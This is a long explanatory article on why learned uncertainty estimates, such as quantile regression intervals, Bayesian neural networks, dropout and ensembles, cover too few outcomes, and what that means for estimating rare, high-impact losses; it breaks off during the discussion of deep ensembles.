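# Why learned uncertainty estimates cover too little, and what that does to estimates of rare, high-impact events

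## What does it mean for an uncertainty estimate to cover too little?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a weather service might give a 90% interval of 14 to 21 degrees for tomorrow's high. Many prediction intervals now come from learned models, which a computer has fitted to past examples. Intervals under-cover when they contain the outcome less often than the stated probability.

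Covering too little can be fairly harmless in everyday use. Few people suffer if the temperature falls outside the predicted range on 15% of days instead of 10%. It matters more when someone uses the same kind of model to judge the risk of a flood, a market crash or a serious failure of an AI system, because those judgements depend on outcomes outside the range, where the model has the fewest examples to learn from.

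### Counting the misses

An interval's nominal level is the stated probability that it will contain the outcome. Coverage is the share of new outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and the miss rate is the share that fall outside. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts with 90% intervals, and 78 of the outcomes fall inside. The nominal level is 90%, the coverage is 78% and the miss rate is 22%.

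The miss rate is usually more informative than coverage, because a small drop in coverage can multiply the misses. When coverage falls from 90% to 78%, the miss rate rises from 10% to 22%, which is more than twice as many surprises as the user had planned for. At high nominal levels, even smaller drops have a larger effect. A fall from 99.9% to 99.5% multiplies the misses by five.

A count over 100 forecasts only estimates long-run coverage, so some of any gap may be luck. If the true coverage were 90% and the forecasts were independent, a count of 78 or fewer would occur about 3 times in 10,000, which makes luck a poor explanation. A count of 86 or fewer would occur about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that the true coverage is below 90%.

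The limits of an interval are normally quantiles. A quantile is the value that an outcome stays at or below with a given probability. For example, daily rainfall stays at or below its 95% quantile on 19 days out of 20. A two-sided 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, while a one-sided interval with a 90% upper limit has only that limit, the 90% quantile. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines the coverage of an upper limit as the probability that a new outcome lies at or below it. Under-coverage means that this probability is less than the nominal level, and over-coverage means that it is more. The true quantiles of a continuous outcome would give correct coverage by definition, but a learned model has only estimates of them, so its coverage depends on how those estimates err.

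### Noise and ignorance

People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, and this confusion alone produces under-coverage. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains that a confidence interval usually concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, such as an average, while a prediction interval concerns a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast.

The University of Texas' *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed* has a worked example with a straight line fitted through scattered points. At one position on the line, the 95% confidence interval for the average outcome runs from 6.634 to 7.568, a margin of about 0.5 either way. The 95% prediction interval for a single outcome at the same position runs from 5.139 to 9.062, a margin of about 2. The second is wider because two variances add up:

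variance of the prediction error = variance of the outcome around its average + variance of the estimated average

Both margins use the same multiplier, so the ratio of their squares gives the share of the total variance that comes from not knowing the average exactly, which is about 6%. The other 94% is scatter. More data would shrink the uncertainty about the average toward zero but would not reduce the scatter. If someone presented the narrow interval as a 95% forecast of single outcomes, it would miss more than half of them, assuming the scatter is roughly bell-shaped.

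These two sources of uncertainty are called aleatoric and epistemic, or more plainly, noise and ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only their uncertainty about the word.

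Ignorance produces two kinds of uncertainty. The best straight line has to be estimated from limited data, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the resulting doubt approximation uncertainty. A straight line may also be the wrong shape, and they call doubt about that model uncertainty. The variance formula above covers only the first kind, because it assumes that a straight line is the right shape. This omission is common. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use these words, notes that machine-learning researchers usually associate epistemic uncertainty with the trained parameters.

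The line between noise and ignorance is also less clear than the coin example suggests. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more critical, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different mathematical quantities, and that this causes some of their disagreements. Coverage doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line, because an interval has to allow for everything that can move the outcome away from the forecast. An interval that allows only for noise will tend to be too narrow.

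### How 90% overall can mean 9% for some

So far coverage has meant marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Conditional coverage is coverage for cases with given features, such as patients over 80 or rivers with steep catchments. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and the average over all patients may be a poor guide to that.

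When cases fall into a limited number of groups, marginal coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain this relation in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on adjusting intervals with held-out data.

Take 1,000 cases, of which 900 belong to a common group and 100 to a rare one. The intervals have a nominal level of 90%, and 900 of the 1,000 outcomes fall inside, so the overall figure is exactly right. Now suppose that coverage in the common group is 99%. That accounts for 891 of the 900 hits and leaves 9 for the rare group, which has 100 cases:

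0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%

Coverage in the rare group is 9%, and 91 of the 100 misses fall there. Someone who checks only the overall figure won't see that the intervals for the rare group are nearly always wrong. The example is extreme because the rare group is so small. If it held 20% of the cases, the same arithmetic would give it coverage of 54%, still far below 90%.

The definition of marginal coverage allows this. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, note that intervals with a marginal guarantee may under-cover a minority and make up for it by over-covering the majority. The pattern is also to be expected because models tend to be less accurate for groups with few training examples, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains. Rare situations have few examples almost by definition.

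The groups have to be defined by features the forecaster knows beforehand, not by the outcome. If all cases have identical features, the largest 10% of outcomes all exceed a perfectly correct 90% upper limit. A flood forecast can therefore be faulted for under-covering on days when heavy rain was already in the data, but not just because its misses fell on days with high water.

### Why coverage alone is not enough

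An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage because it contains every outcome, but it is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that returns the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set with probability 10%. It has 90% coverage both overall and for every possible set of features, so it passes the conditional test that the two-group example failed, even though it doesn't use the data.

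So a useful interval has to be narrow as well. Width is the distance between the two limits, and the usual aim is the smallest width that still gives the nominal coverage. Forecasters can put both into one number, the interval score, in which lower is better. In the form that Feldman and colleagues use, with α for the nominal miss rate, it reads:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

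For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the score penalizes each unit of distance outside the interval as much as 20 units of width. Suppose one interval runs from 10 to 20 and a wider one from 8 to 24. If the outcome is 15, the narrow interval scores 10 and the wide one 16. If the outcome is 23, the narrow interval scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 and the wide one 16. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the narrow interval does better on average as long as 23 comes up less than one time in ten. For a 99% interval the factor would be 200, and the narrow interval would do better only if 23 came up less than one time in a hundred.

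### The tail of a loss distribution

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme values. Suppose a firm's yearly losses have the following distribution, written as counts out of 1,000 typical years:

| Years out of 1,000 | Loss in each such year |
|---|---|
| 900 | 1 million |
| 90 | 5 million |
| 9 | 20 million |
| 1 | 200 million |

The last two rows are the tail. Banks and insurers commonly describe it with two numbers.

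Value at risk is a high quantile of the loss, used as a limit that losses should rarely exceed. At the 99% level it is 5 million here, since the loss is at most 5 million in 990 of the 1,000 years. It is the upper limit of a one-sided prediction interval with a nominal level of 99%. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, calls value at risk a measure of the "worst expected loss" over a given period and at a given confidence level. That phrase could easily mislead a newcomer, since the loss exceeds 5 million in the other ten years and value at risk does not measure by how much.

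Expected shortfall, which some authors call conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the cases beyond the value at risk. Here those cases are nine years at 20 million and one at 200 million, so the expected shortfall at the 99% level is (9 × 20 + 200) / 10 = 38 million. If the worst year cost 2 billion instead of 200 million, the value at risk would remain 5 million, but the expected shortfall would rise to 218 million. The Basel rules for market risk have since shifted to expected shortfall.

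A model can have correct coverage at one level and still badly understate the losses beyond it. Suppose a model gets everything in the same table right except the worst year, which it puts at 20 million like the other nine. Its 99% limit is still 5 million, with coverage of exactly 99%, but its expected shortfall is 20 million, about half the true figure. If the coverage is wrong too, the errors can compound.

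### The two errors have different costs

An interval can be too narrow or too wide, and people rarely mind the two equally. Chatfield gives the example of a sales manager deciding how much stock to make, where too much ties up money in inventory and too little loses customers. Those two costs may be similar in size, but for a flood they are not. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out that in flood protection or the reserves of banks and insurers, an outcome outside the interval is often itself a high-impact event, and that the danger usually lies on one side only. Flood walls protect against high water, not low water, so a one-sided upper limit is the natural tool.

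When guessing too low costs much more than guessing too high, the best choice is a high quantile. Suppose a city is choosing the height of a flood wall, and each centimetre by which the wall is too low costs 99 times as much as each centimetre by which it is too high. Adding a centimetre wastes 1 unit of money if the water would have stayed below the wall anyway, and saves 99 units if it would have come over. The expected waste equals the expected saving when the water has a 99% chance of staying below the wall, so the best height is the 99% quantile of the water level. If the model's estimate of that quantile is too low, the city saves a little on concrete but takes on a much larger expected cost in flood damage.

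This is why Bai and colleagues treat over-coverage as typically tolerable and under-coverage as a failure. That seems right as a default for upper limits on a loss, but over-coverage can also do harm. A bank that holds reserves against losses that never come has less to lend, and people in a town that evacuates every spring will stop listening to the warnings. Over-coverage does occur in practice. In the two-group example above, the common group's users asked for 90% intervals but got 99% intervals, which were wider than they needed to be.

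## Why can a correct model trained on ample data still cover too little?

Some intervals cover too little because the model has the wrong form or because the world has changed since the data was collected, but under-coverage doesn't require either. Even a model with the correct form, fitted to ten times as many examples as it has features, will usually under-cover. Bai and colleagues have calculated by how much for one simple setting.

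### Quantile regression

The standard way to learn an upper limit from data is quantile regression, which dates from the 1970s. It picks the limit that minimizes a lopsided penalty, the pinball loss. With *a* for the nominal level, the loss on one example is:

a × (outcome − limit), if the outcome is above the limit

(1 − a) × (limit − outcome), if the outcome is at or below it

At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the limit and 0.1 for each unit it is below. This is the same trade-off as the flood wall, with a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. By the same argument, the limit with the lowest expected loss is the true 90% quantile.

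In the linear version, the limit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training finds the weights (the coefficients) and the constant (the intercept) that give the lowest total loss on the training examples. With unlimited data this would find the true quantile, but with limited data the result also fits the noise in those examples.

### How large the shortfall is

Bai and colleagues studied quantile regression under favourable conditions. Each outcome is a weighted sum of *d* features plus noise. The features follow a normal distribution, and the noise is independent of them and can have almost any smooth distribution. The true quantile is then also a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form linear quantile regression fits, so the model is correct. The number of training examples, *n*, is much larger than *d*.

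They proved that as *d* and *n* grow large with a small, fixed ratio between them, coverage for levels above one half settles close to:

coverage ≈ a − (a − 1/2) × d/n

The formula does not depend on any property of the noise. With a 90% limit and ten examples per feature, it gives a coverage of 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. The miss rate is therefore 14% instead of 10%, which is 40% more misses than the user planned for. With a 95% limit, coverage is 90.5% and the misses nearly double.

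A large dataset does not prevent undercoverage by itself, because the shortfall depends only on the ratio of features to examples, d/n. A model with 100 features and 1,000 examples has the same expected shortfall in coverage as one with 100,000 features and a million examples. Classical statistical theory does not predict this shortfall because it keeps the number of features fixed as the data grow, so d/n goes to zero. In that theory, coverage still deviates from the nominal level by an amount of order 1/√n, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low. This is a fair description of a small model trained on a large dataset, but not of models that gain features as their data accumulate.

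### Why the errors don't cancel

The fitted coefficients differ somewhat from the true ones, which makes the limit too high for some inputs and too low for others. In the setting of the theorem, errors in the two directions are equally common and equally large, but they don't affect coverage equally.

Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a 90% quantile of 1.28. Setting the limit 0.5 too high raises coverage to 96.3%, a gain of 6.3 points, while setting it 0.5 too low reduces coverage to 78.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. If each error affects half the inputs, average coverage is 87.3%, even though the limit is right on average.

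The losses are larger because outcomes lie more densely just below the limit than just above it, so lowering the limit excludes more outcomes than raising it by the same amount would add. The distribution function, which gives the probability that the noise is at or below a value, is therefore concave in the upper tail, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. This holds for any noise distribution with a single peak, if the limit is above the peak.

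To get from here to the formula, write q for the true quantile of the noise, f(q) for the noise density at that point and f′(q) for the density's slope there. The error of the fitted limit has two parts. The coefficients contribute an error that varies from input to input, with mean zero and variance τ². The intercept contributes an error e that is the same for every input. A second-order expansion then gives:

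coverage ≈ a + f(q) × e + ½ × f′(q) × τ²

The first-order effect of the coefficient errors has averaged out. Their second-order effect remains, and it lowers coverage because the density slopes downward in the upper tail. Bai and colleagues worked out both errors for small d/n:

τ² ≈ [a(1 − a) / f(q)²] × d/n

e ≈ −[a(1 − a) f′(q) + (2a − 1) f(q)²] / [2 f(q)³] × d/n

Putting these into the expansion gives the change in coverage from each source:

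from the coefficients: [a(1 − a) f′(q) / 2f(q)²] × d/n

from the intercept: −[a(1 − a) f′(q) / 2f(q)²] × d/n − (a − 1/2) × d/n

The terms that contain the noise density are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and −(a − 1/2) × d/n is left.

Normal noise is a good check. At the 90% level, its density is 0.1755 and the slope of the density is −0.225. With ten examples per feature, τ² is 0.292, so the typical error in the limit is 0.54 standard deviations of the noise, about the size used in the example above. The coefficient errors change coverage by ½ × (−0.225) × 0.292 = −0.033. The intercept is too low by 0.041, which lowers coverage by another 0.007, for a total change of −0.04.

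The intercept can also be too high. If the upper tail of the noise is exponential, the coefficient errors lower coverage by 0.045 and the intercept error raises it by 0.005, for the same total of −0.04. So a low intercept can't be the general explanation, and Bai and colleagues identify the coefficient errors as the main source of under-coverage. They support this with a second theorem, for levels above 75%, which doesn't assume normal features and lets the spread of the noise vary with the features. It does assume that the intercept is known, the true quantile is linear and the distributions are suitably symmetric. Under those conditions, any slightly wrong set of coefficients under-covers by at least a constant times its squared error, whichever method produced the coefficients.

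### The shortfall as overfitting

The cancellation looks like a lucky accident of the algebra. Counting training examples makes it less mysterious.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 100 features, and the nominal level is 90%. With that many coefficients to adjust, the fitted limit passes exactly through about 100 of the training outcomes. The pinball loss acts as if each outcome above the limit pulls it up with a force of 0.9 and each outcome below pulls it down with a force of 0.1. An outcome exactly on the limit exerts some force between these two. At the best fit, all the forces balance.

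Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) proved in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* that the direction of an example's force shows which side of the example's outcome the limit would fall on after refitting the model without that example. If the force is upward, the new limit would lie below the outcome and fail to cover it.

When d/n is small, the forces from the outcomes on the limit are spread roughly evenly between 0.1 downward and 0.9 upward, because the noise density hardly changes over the short distances involved. About 90 of these 100 forces are therefore upward, and their average is 0.4 upward. For everything to balance, 50 outcomes must lie above the limit and 850 below it:

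50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 850 × 0.1

If each of the 1,000 examples were left out of the fit in turn, the model would miss the 50 outcomes above the limit and the 90 on the limit that pull it upward. Those 140 misses give the theorem's 14% miss rate. The training data don't show this rate because only 50 training outcomes lie above the fitted limit. The limit has shifted to meet the other 90, and it can't do that for outcomes outside the training data. The shape of the noise doesn't affect the result because only a narrow stretch of its density matters, and the density is nearly flat there.

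### How well the formula holds up

Bai and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with 100 features. They varied d/n from 0.02 to 0.5 and fitted eight random problems at each setting. The results matched their full equations very closely. The simple formula, which approximates those equations, was also very accurate for 80% limits at nearly all ratios, but for 90% and 95% limits only when d/n was small.

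That restriction matters for high limits. For normal noise and ten examples per feature, the simple formula predicts 94% coverage for a nominal 99% limit, but solving the full equations gives about 91%. Raising the nominal level to 99.9% or higher doesn't help, because the miss rate levels off at about 9%. With five examples per feature, it levels off at about 17%.

Gibbs and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 300 examples, normal noise and a 90% limit, repeating it 100 times for each number of features. The miss rate was reliably close to the 10% target with one feature, visibly too high with 15 or 30 features (the simple formula gives 12% and 14%), and more than 20% with 90 features.

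Real data are less tidy. Bai and colleagues fitted 90% limits to six public datasets, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. They compared a linear model with a narrow neural network (64 units per layer), a wide one (512 units per layer), and a wide one in which they trained only the last layer. Coverage on the test data, in percent and averaged over eight runs, was:

| Data | Features | Training examples | Linear | Narrow network | Wide network | Wide, last layer only |
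|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in communities | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike rentals | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Student achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| Medical spending, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

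The linear models covered close to 90% of outcomes, as the theorem suggests, since most of these datasets have at least 40 examples per feature. The crime data have only 16, for which the formula gives 87.5%, within run-to-run variation of the observed 88.6%. The wide network covered between 63% and 88%. On the crime data it missed 37% of outcomes instead of 10%, and even with a 95% limit it missed 26%.

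Applying the formula to a network by counting its parameters would be a mistake. The network with only its last layer trained has 512 adjustable weights, about one for every three examples in the crime data. The formula would put its coverage near 77%, but it reached 88%, presumably because training ended before the network had fitted the data as closely as it could.

The linear formula can also overstate the problem. To test higher ratios on real data, Bai and colleagues kept all the features of one medical dataset and discarded training examples:

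| d/n | Coverage by the simple formula | Observed coverage | Observed with artificial outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 84.8% | 83.7% |

The artificial outcomes came from a linear model with normal noise, so in that column the model is correct by construction. Coverage was about the same in both columns, which suggests that the wrong shape did not cause the under-coverage. But the shortfall was only about a third of what the formula gives. The authors take the experiment as evidence that their theory may hold broadly for real data. That seems right for the direction of the error but not its size. One possible reason is that many of the 139 features carry overlapping information, so the model has fewer than 139 effective features.

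At the other extreme, with far more features than examples, coverage falls close to 50%, whether the user asked for 80% or 99%. Bai and colleagues proved that if the noise is symmetric, gradient descent (the usual stepwise method of training) then converges to a model that exactly fits every training outcome. The pinball loss of such a model is zero on the training data at every nominal level, so the choice of level does not affect the result. The model in effect predicts the outcome itself, and a new outcome is about as likely to fall above that prediction as below it.

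### Asking for a higher level

An obvious remedy is to ask for more than 90% in order to get 90%. The theorem says how much more. If *c* is the level to enter and *a* the coverage wanted, then c − (c − 1/2) × d/n has to equal *a*, and solving for *c* gives:

c = (a − d/2n) / (1 − d/n)

For 90% coverage with ten examples per feature, the corrected level is 0.85 / 0.9 = 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues attribute the same correction to Bai and colleagues but print the denominator as 1 − d/2n. This must be a mistake, because it would give 0.895, lowering the level when it needs to go up.

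The correction has the same limits as the formula. For normal noise, the full equations give coverage of about 89% at a nominal level of 0.944, so the correction removes most but not all of the shortfall. It also relies on the linear model with normal features, and it would have overcorrected on the medical data above.

Gibbs and colleagues avoid these assumptions by measuring the shortfall instead of calculating it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, one fits the model without one example, checks whether the resulting limit covers that example, and repeats this for every example. The share covered is an estimate of coverage on new data, so one can raise the nominal level until the share reaches 90%. Refitting the model for each example would take as many fits as there are examples at every level tried, but their result about the direction of the forces reduces this to one fit per level.

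In their simulations with normal noise, raising the level achieved 90% coverage up to d/n = 0.1. Beyond that, even a level just short of 100% left coverage below 90%. This fits the full equations, in which the miss rate levels off at about 9% for d/n = 0.1 and at 17% for d/n = 0.2. A forecaster can therefore keep misses to 10% of outcomes at the first ratio but not at the second.

### Penalties and constants

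Regularization limits overfitting directly. Gibbs and colleagues used a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. A strong enough penalty can restore coverage without changing the nominal level, but it usually leaves the coefficients further from their true values than necessary. When Gibbs and colleagues tuned the penalty and the nominal level together, the coefficient errors were smaller at every ratio they tried.

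Another reason to want a penalty is that the coverage theorem describes a typical training set, and an unlucky one can be much worse. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, studied this for least-squares regression, which predicts the average outcome instead of a quantile. Without a penalty, the squared error of the predictions has a heavy upper tail across possible training sets. If there are five more examples than features, the chance that this error exceeds a large value x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x³, so doubling x makes exceeding it only about eight times less likely. A ridge penalty bounds the error. The risk of a large error is greatest when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, and it falls quickly as the difference between them grows. Zhu and Lu did not study coverage, but quantile regression without a penalty may well have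 a similar weakness.

The other simple remedy is to add a constant to the limit. Gibbs and colleagues tested a version that fixes the constant first, fits the coefficients around it, and chooses the constant by leave-one-out coverage. This also fails at high ratios. From d/n = 0.3 upward, the procedure nearly always chose the largest constant allowed, ten standard deviations of the noise, and the limit still under-covered. Raising the maximum did not help, probably because the coefficients are fitted after the constant is fixed and bring the limit back down to the training outcomes.

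Adding the constant after the fit avoids that problem, but choosing it then requires examples that the model was not trained on. *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, by Romano, Patterson and Candès, combines quantile regression with split conformal prediction in this way, which leaves fewer examples for training.

Both the level adjustment and the constant gave accurate coverage in simulations at every ratio tested when combined with a ridge penalty. Gibbs and colleagues then tried them on two real datasets, using 400 examples to predict crime rates and 200 to predict how often people share news articles. They formed two-sided 90% intervals and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits. As the number of features grew, plain quantile regression's intervals missed the true value far too often, while those from all the corrected methods missed it close to the intended 10% of the time. The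 two methods with a ridge penalty gave the narrowest intervals among those with accurate coverage.

The weakness of the two ridge methods is where their misses fall. One measure of this is how strongly the misses are related to each feature. If a feature marks membership of a group, for example, a strong relation means that coverage in that group differs from the nominal level. The ridge methods did better on this measure than plain quantile regression or the split conformal method, but worse than a third correction by the same authors, which includes a trial value for the new outcome in the fit. The third method gives wider intervals and needs heavy computation for each new case. None of the three was best on every measure, and a user who cares about a rare group might reasonably accept the wider intervals.

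### The same error in predicted probabilities

Many risk models give a probability instead of a limit, such as a 5% chance that a machine will fail this year. A common simple choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves a parallel result for this model. Even if the logistic model is exactly right and there are many more examples than features, its probabilities are too extreme, by an amount roughly proportional to the ratio of features to examples, d/n. Events that the model gives a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time. By symmetry, events that it gives a 5% chance happen more than 5% of the time, so low estimates of risk tend to be too low.

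The S-shaped curve is concave above one half, so errors in the coefficients pull the true average probability below the predicted one. The sign of the bias depends on this curvature. With a different curve, constructed to bend upward just above one half, the model is under-confident there. In simulations this under-confidence was weak and appeared only for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

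A logistic regression trained on 25,000 photographs from five categories, with 3,072 features per image, was over-confident. It was more over-confident when the real categories were replaced with artificial ones drawn from a logistic model, even though it then had exactly the right form. A penalty on large coefficients generally reduces this over-confidence, but the penalty strength that gives the best-calibrated probabilities may not give the most accurate classifications.

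## Why do neural networks and ensembles report too little spread?

Neural networks can usually fit their training outcomes more closely than the linear models in the coverage theorem can, so overfitting alone tends to make their intervals too narrow. Most methods for producing those intervals also measure only part of the uncertainty.

Four methods are common: a single network that predicts its own error variance, variational inference, dropout at prediction time, and the deep ensemble. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared all four on five regression datasets. For each training size they drew 50 random training sets, trained small networks from scratch on each, and measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals on a fixed test set. The table gives average coverage in percent, first with 30 training examples and then with the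 largest number tested:

| Data (largest training set) | Single network | Variational inference | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (500) | 0 → 4 | 50 → 77 | 60 → 84 | 60 → 56 |
| Building energy (200) | 0 → 2 | 52 → 86 | 76 → 92 | 60 → 81 |
| Concrete strength (500) | 0 → 11 | 36 → 55 | 47 → 59 | 47 → 39 |
| Robot arm (500) | 0 → 20 | 21 → 72 | 33 → 85 | 39 → 69 |
| Yacht resistance (100) | 0 → 0 | 59 → 80 | 62 → 76 | 76 → 89 |

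The four methods produced 88 such averages, including those at intermediate training sizes, and only one reached 90%. Many networks are trained on far more data, but a forecaster of rare events may well have only a few hundred relevant examples.

### Learned variance

A regression network can have two outputs for each input, a mean and a variance. Training then usually minimizes this loss, summed over the examples:

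½ × log(variance) + residual² / (2 × variance)

For a given residual (the outcome minus the predicted mean), the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared residual. The network therefore learns how far the training outcomes lie from its own fitted mean, which training has already moved toward those outcomes.

Ordinary least squares shows how much this matters. Suppose there are half as many features as examples, and the features and noise are normal. The average squared residual on the training data is then about half the noise variance, while the average squared error on new cases is about twice the noise variance. A 90% interval based on the training residuals covers only 59% of new outcomes.

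A network can even fit every training outcome exactly. The residuals are then zero, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks, without ever reaching a minimum. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the objective as completely unstable at this point. Zhan and colleagues trained networks with about 4,900 adjustable weights on at most 500 examples, and the single networks' intervals had almost no width. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) reported a milder form of the problem, in which a fitted network matched the true mean almost perfectly but significantly underestimated the variance.

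The learned variance can also be too large. Early in training, the network can lower its loss where it fits poorly by raising the variance instead of improving the mean. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) demonstrated this on a quadratic curve. With no penalty on the variance part of the network, the mean never fit the curve, and when the penalty was too strong, the network could not learn how the noise varied across inputs. An intermediate penalty let it learn both.

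Another remedy is to estimate the variance from data that was not used to fit the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) does this after training, using the network's internal features. One version, an ensemble with heavy-tailed predictions, over-covered at every level except 99%, while a version with narrower intervals under-covered at every level except 80%.

A prediction interval based only on the noise variance leaves out the error in the fitted mean, even when the variance is correct. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) tested such intervals and found that they usually under-covered. Larger samples should reduce the error in the fitted mean, but they barely improved coverage, which suggests that this error is not the only problem. The paper also attributes the under-coverage to a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise,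 which more data would not correct.

### Variational inference

Bayesian methods are meant to account for the error in the fit. They average forecasts over the posterior, a distribution over the parameter values that the data and prior assumptions leave plausible, to get the predictive distribution. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for a network with thousands or millions of weights, so variational inference approximates it with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. This family is usually factorised, meaning that it treats the parameters as independent.

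Take two parameters, *a* and *b*, whose true posterior is normal. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Apart from a constant, the log of the posterior density is:

−(a² − 1.8ab + b²) / (2 × 0.19), where 0.19 = 1 − 0.9²

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(approximation / posterior), taken over the approximation. If *a* and *b* are independent under the approximation, with mean 0 and variance s² each, the product ab averages to zero. The divergence is then:

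s²/0.19 − log(s²) + constant

This is smallest at s² = 0.19, about a fifth of the true variance. The approximate 90% interval for *a* runs from −0.72 to 0.72 instead of −1.64 to 1.64 and holds only 53% of the true posterior probability.

The posterior in this example is a thin diagonal ellipse. The divergence heavily penalizes placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the approximation shrinks until it fits across the narrow part of the ellipse. The value 0.19 is the variance *a* would have if *b* were known exactly.

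The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecast combines the parameters. The sum a + b has a true variance of 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38, a tenth of the true value. The difference a − b has a true variance of 0.2, and the approximation again gives 0.38, nearly twice the true value. So a factorised posterior can also make some intervals too wide.

Noise in the outcome reduces the effect of both errors on coverage. If the outcome were exactly a + b, the approximate 90% interval would contain it only 40% of the time. If the outcome also included noise with a variance of 20, and the forecaster knew that variance, the interval would contain it 87% of the time. This effect may be why reported shortfalls vary so much. In Zhan and colleagues' study, variational inference covered between 21% and 59% of outcomes with 30 training examples, and between 55% and 86% with the largest training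 sets.

*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller shortfall and a way to reduce it. The method resamples the original dataset with replacement to make several new ones, fits a factorised approximation to each, and averages the fitted distributions. The centres of the fits vary across datasets in a correlated way, which restores the missing diagonal shape. In the example above, if each new dataset is as large as the original, the variance of *a* after averaging is 0.19 + 1 = 1.19 in large samples, slightly more than the true value of 1.

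Fan and colleagues suggest halving this variance when the model is correct, arguing that its two parts are then equal, but they are equal only if the parameters are uncorrelated. Here the parts are 0.19 and 1, so halving their sum would give 0.595, which is again too small.

They tested the method on neural networks in six simulated settings where the model assumed normal noise but the true noise had heavier tails. Nominal 95% intervals covered 92.9% to 93.8% of outcomes with plain variational inference, and 94.6% to 95.7% with bagging. They measured coverage on the original data, not on new outcomes, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well both methods perform.

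### Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, which makes overfitting less likely. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at prediction time. The forecaster runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, this approximates Bayesian averaging.

The width of the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate *p*, the probability of switching off a unit. Suppose that dropout acts only on the last layer, whose units each contribute an amount to the output, and that the contributions of the units still on are scaled up to keep the average unchanged. Then:

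variance of the output = p/(1 − p) × sum of the squared contributions

Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine and the spread by three, if the weights stay the same. The number of training examples affects the variance only through the weights. Choosing *p* by convention therefore also determines much of the interval's width.

In Zhan and colleagues' study, dropout generally had the best coverage of the four methods at the larger training sizes. Their dropout networks also predicted a variance, and switching off units probably kept that variance from collapsing by making the training data harder to memorize. Dropout still covered only 59% of outcomes for concrete strength.

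### Ensembles and the error they share

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and usually the same training data. They differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and the spread among those predictions is used to estimate uncertainty about the fit.

At a given input, one can write each member's prediction as:

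prediction of member m = truth + B + V(m)

Here B is the shared bias, the error that members have in common, and V(m) is the part that varies with the random seed and averages to zero. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's gives V(1) − V(2), in which B has cancelled. So the spread estimates the variance of V and carries no information about B. The expected squared error of an average of M members is:

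B² + variance of V / M

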